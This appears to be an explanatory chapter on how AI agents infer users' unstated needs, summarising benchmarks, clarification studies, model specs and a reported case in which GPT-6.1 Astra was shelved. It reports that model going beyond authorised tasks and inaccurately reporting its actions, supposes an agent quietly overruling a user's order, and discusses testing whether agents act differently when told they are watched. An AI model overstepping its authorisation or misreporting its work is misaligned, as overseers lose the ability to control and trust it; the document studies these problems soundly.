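The test has 205 scenarios with four kinds of unstated requirement. Some concern the purpose of a request. For example, a user who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want emergency calls to come through. Others concern irreversible harm, as when someone asks an agent to delete old documents but means only those with a backup. A third kind concerns privacy, as when an agent forwarding an email thread to a supplier should remove internal comments about prices. The accessibility scenarios involve needs the agent can discover, such as a user's poor eyesight.

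Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. The table shows how often six of them met every requirement in a scenario.

| Model | All (205) | Purpose (70) | Irreversible harm (56) | Privacy (46) | Accessibility (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 41.4% | 48.2% | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
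| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 45.7% | 35.7% | 30.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 24.3% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.2% | 12.9% | 14.3% | 6.5% | 9.1% |

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of the 16 models, met an average of 72.7% of each scenario's requirements, so many of its failures were partial. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5 beat GPT-5.2. Giving models more time to reason raised scores by at most 1.5 points.

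Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but missed others that it could have discovered. Some agents acted without looking for relevant information. Others turned on the main feature but neglected the settings it depends on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

The 48.3% comes from deliberately difficult scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how often agents mishandle ordinary requests. A language model drafted the scenarios and made them harder until a leading model failed. After people revised them, the researchers kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone by following written rules for each scenario. It responded consistently 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated the same actions, but its responses could still differ from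 a real iPhone's.

An author and two other experts had to agree that users would expect each requirement. This filters out eccentric requirements, but the users are imaginary, so nobody could ask them. The agents couldn't ask either, whereas a human assistant who noticed the unusual balance in the earbud scenario might have asked whether to change it while the user was sharing the earbuds.

### When a question is worth asking

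Questions cost time and attention, so an agent that asked about everything would be useless. A simple rule is to ask when

cost of the question < probability of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the bank customer would need one minute to answer a question from the chatbot and two hours to sort out a wrong payment. If the chatbot estimates a 10% chance that she doesn't want to pay from her current account today, guessing would waste 0.1 × 120 = 12 minutes of her time on average, so it should ask. If it were ordering her bread, with the same 10% chance of choosing the wrong loaf but only five minutes' annoyance if it did, guessing would waste half a minute on average, so it should order without asking. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 120 for the rent and 1 in 5 for the bread.

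The rule assumes that the answer removes all the risk, but how much it removes depends on the question. If the chatbot asks "From which account, and when?", the chance of a mistake might fall to 1%, for an expected loss of 1 + 0.01 × 120 = 2.2 minutes. If it asks "Is there anything else I should know?", she may say no because she thinks the credit card is obvious. If the chance of a mistake then falls only to 9.5%, the expected loss is 12.4 minutes, slightly worse than not asking.

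The rule also relies on the chatbot's own estimate of the probability of a mistake. If the chatbot hasn't considered the credit card, that estimate will be near zero and it won't ask. An agent may therefore fail to ask because it has missed other things the user might mean, and telling it to ask more questions won't necessarily fix that.

Sometimes an agent can save the user time by looking up missing information instead of asking for it. For example, the chatbot might learn from the bank's records that the customer always pays her rent by credit card. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates how far the literal answer falls short of what the user needs, and uses the estimate to limit how much it looks up. When a user asks where Lin Wei is, the literal answer is that she is in the café. The agent guesses that the user may want to talk to her, checks whether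 she is free, and finds that she is busy.

In a test of 100 such questions, this approach covered more of the users' unstated needs than an otherwise similar agent did, but the gain was only 0.07 on the researchers' measure. The size of the estimated gap also poorly predicted how much looking things up would help. The rule also doesn't account for the privacy of the people the agent looks up. In the simulated town that Li and colleagues built, the agent can look up characters' moods and unspoken goals. A user might want to know whether Lin Wei is in a good mood, but the agent would still need her permission to find out.

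### Whether, when and what agents ask

An answer can come too late to be useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from 84 tasks and giving it to the agent at a set point. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

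| When the agent got the information | Goal, short tool-use tasks | Input, short tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the short tasks, agents gained 40 percentage points from learning the goal at the start. The gain was still 38 points when they learned it after a tenth of the task, but only 10 after three-tenths. Gulati and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent's early commitment to a goal. Almost everything an agent does depends on its goal, so a wrong assumption at the start spoils most of the later work, and the agent can't always undo that work once it learns the actual goal.

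They also state that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code-repair results contradict this. Learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The samples are also small. The first column is based on 18 combinations of task and model, so the drop from 78% to 50% is a difference of five combinations.

In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask a simulated user for help with incomplete office tasks. Each model had 100 sessions.

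| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | never asked | not reported |

GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as whether "first quarter" referred to the financial or the calendar year. Claude asked broader questions, such as about the output format, and never more than one per session. Every task lacked some information, so it isn't obviously excessive that GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of the sessions, though Gulati and colleagues describe it as asking too much. Its low success rate doesn't show that its questions were bad, because the tasks were so hard that agents usually failed even with complete instructions.

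Both models that asked did so late. If an agent needs to know which year the user means, it should ask before building the table.

### Users who leave things out and change their minds

The simulated user in that experiment had a fixed goal and always gave the right answer. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, September 2026) used a more difficult one.

1. The user's first message is faulty. It may omit a requirement, for instance, or rest on a false assumption.
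2. The user has limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and proposing something the user rejects uses more. When too little is left, the agent has to act on what it already knows.
3. The user's goal may change during the conversation, sometimes because of a question from the agent, and the user doesn't announce the change in full.

A program tracks the user's current goal and controls what the user may reveal, and a language model puts that information into words. The researchers therefore always know what the user wants. The third feature is the most realistic because a question can lead someone to form an intention as well as reveal one.

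These are the success rates for agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Agent | Online shopping | Shop customer service | Airline customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Uses a plain asking method | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Best method for each setting | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

Asking helped much more in customer service, where the agent changes orders and bookings, than in shopping. One of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded at shopping only 45.6% of the time, worse than never asking, although they write that asking consistently improved performance. Success rates fell when users changed their minds, but they fell less with the better asking methods.

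The agent sometimes made a successful purchase without finding out everything the user wanted. In more than 60% of successful purchases with the plain asking method, it had not drawn out all the hidden requirements. It had presumably guessed the rest or happened to pick a product that met them.

### Working out goals from a mistaken plan

Sikes and Sreedharan studied people who leave goals out of their requests because they misunderstand the agent's situation. They used 500 standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The agent received only some of the user's goals and the plan she expected it to follow, which was based on mistaken beliefs about the starting position. If the user expects the robot to photograph a rock on its way to a crater, for example, she may want the photograph too. The agent had to list all her goals without adding any she didn't have.

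None of the models asked a question on its own, which isn't very surprising, because the prompt told them to name the goals and gave them nobody to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, answered as the user. The table shows how often two of the models got the complete list of goals right.

| Puzzle | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
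|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking the user questions tripled Gemma's score on the blocks puzzle but made Qwen worse at four of the five puzzles. When Qwen asked, 36% of its answers included goals the user didn't have, up from 11%. These results are partly due to the simulated user, which sometimes gave false answers that the models had little reason to doubt. At other times it listed every goal, which left the model nothing to infer. These are small open models, and the puzzles are very different from real tasks like paying the rent, but the results show that an agent can ask a question and end up with a less accurate idea of what the user wants.

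### Simulated users and real ones

Tests with simulated users can overstate how useful questions are if the users reveal too much, and understate it if they reveal too little. *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build websites for four kinds of simulated client, each of whom breaks one of Grice's groups of maxims. One says too little, one rambles, one describes the page in vague metaphors and one contradicts himself. To avoid leaking the answer, the clients reveal only the details the agent asks about. But a real client who is asked about the background colour may well add that she also needs a booking form.

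The client who contradicts himself is even less realistic. He briefly defends his position, then gives the consistent instruction that the researchers started with. A real client with conflicting wishes may have no consistent instruction in mind, so the agent would have to help him choose.

Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated users by having judges identify each user's decision-making style from the messages alone. The judges did much better than chance. This confirms that the five styles differ from one another, but it doesn't show that the simulated users behave like real people.

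They also analysed 16,596 real sessions from an agent platform, collected over ten weeks. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between what the user wrote and wanted. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores. The mismatches may have caused the extra work, or difficult tasks may have caused both. The platform had extracted the users' intentions from the sessions, so a mistake in that step could create a false mismatch or hide a real one.

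Corrections such as "No, the credit card" are a better source of evidence because they come from the user. A researcher would still have to separate misunderstandings from changes of mind, since "Actually, make it Friday" could be either. Sessions without corrections are harder to interpret because the customer may not discover a mistake, such as an overdraft, until the following week.

### What developers tell their models to do

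The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). Under the version of 27 October 2025, models should obey developers and users except in specific categories, such as instructions that would cause harm (OpenAI, 2025).

This ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict, but not how literally to take a single instruction. Two other statements suggest that an agent should infer the user's purpose without adding one of its own. The post on the latest version asks models to work to understand the user's goals and to clarify assumptions and uncertain details, which counts against stopping at the literal result. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* counts against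 reading too much into a request, because it describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models. It describes the character, values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. A ranking of instructions is easier to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a model followed the developer over the user. But a description of character may be more useful for requests like the one about the earbuds, where no instructions conflict and the agent has to judge what a considerate person would do.

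Even an agent that understands its user perfectly won't always know what to do. Suppose the man who is trying to quit smoking tells his agent to order cigarettes. The agent may know that this goes against his plan, but he has given a clear instruction and is entitled to change his mind. It could ask whether he is sure. If it quietly ordered nicotine gum instead, it would be overruling him based on its own interpretation.

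The same tension affects the tests. The successful agent in the earbud scenario changed two accessibility settings that nobody had mentioned. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter count this as correct, but a cautious developer might say the agent exceeded its instructions. Centring the balance is easy to undo, so overstepping here would do little harm, but an agent that made unrequested changes to a company's servers could do real damage.

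### Understanding a limit and keeping to it

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

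The model may have misunderstood the limit, for example by taking permission to fix one program as permission to change anything connected to it. Or it may have understood the limit and gone ahead anyway. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. That fits the second explanation, since a model trained not to give up might treat a limit as another obstacle to overcome. It is also consistent with the first, because a persistent model works for longer and reaches more situations in which the limits are unclear.

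Better judgement about when to ask would help an agent that misunderstands what the user wants. If the agent understands but goes ahead anyway, developers have to change what training rewards. Withholding access to the servers would stop both kinds of agent, but it would also stop legitimate work that needs that access.

Developers could use several kinds of evidence to tell the two apart.

Suppose an agent exceeds an unstated limit in 40 of 100 runs, and in 10 of 100 when the user states it. Most of the original breaches probably came from failing to infer the limit, but the remaining 10 need another explanation. One possibility is incompetence, such as losing track of the instruction during a long task.

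If an agent is asked what it may do, describes the limit correctly and then exceeds it, misunderstanding is less likely. However, the agent may have worked out the limit only because it was asked. In the story about the mouldy crisps, models could say what Mary didn't know when asked, but still failed to use that information a moment later.

Evaluators can test whether an agent recognises a limit by varying whether they tell it that someone is watching. An agent that hasn't recognised the limit has no reason to behave differently when told this. If it breaches the limit much less often when told, it can probably tell which actions its user would object to.

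A developer could examine the model's internals with probes and steering, as in the experiments with Noor's oat milk, to check whether the agent represented the limit but gave it too little weight.

Comparing an agent's report with the record of its actions can indicate whether it distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones. An agent with a poor memory should leave out both kinds at similar rates. If it reports the authorised actions accurately and leaves out mainly the unauthorised ones, it has evidently told them apart. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra mention inaccurate reports but don't break them down this way.
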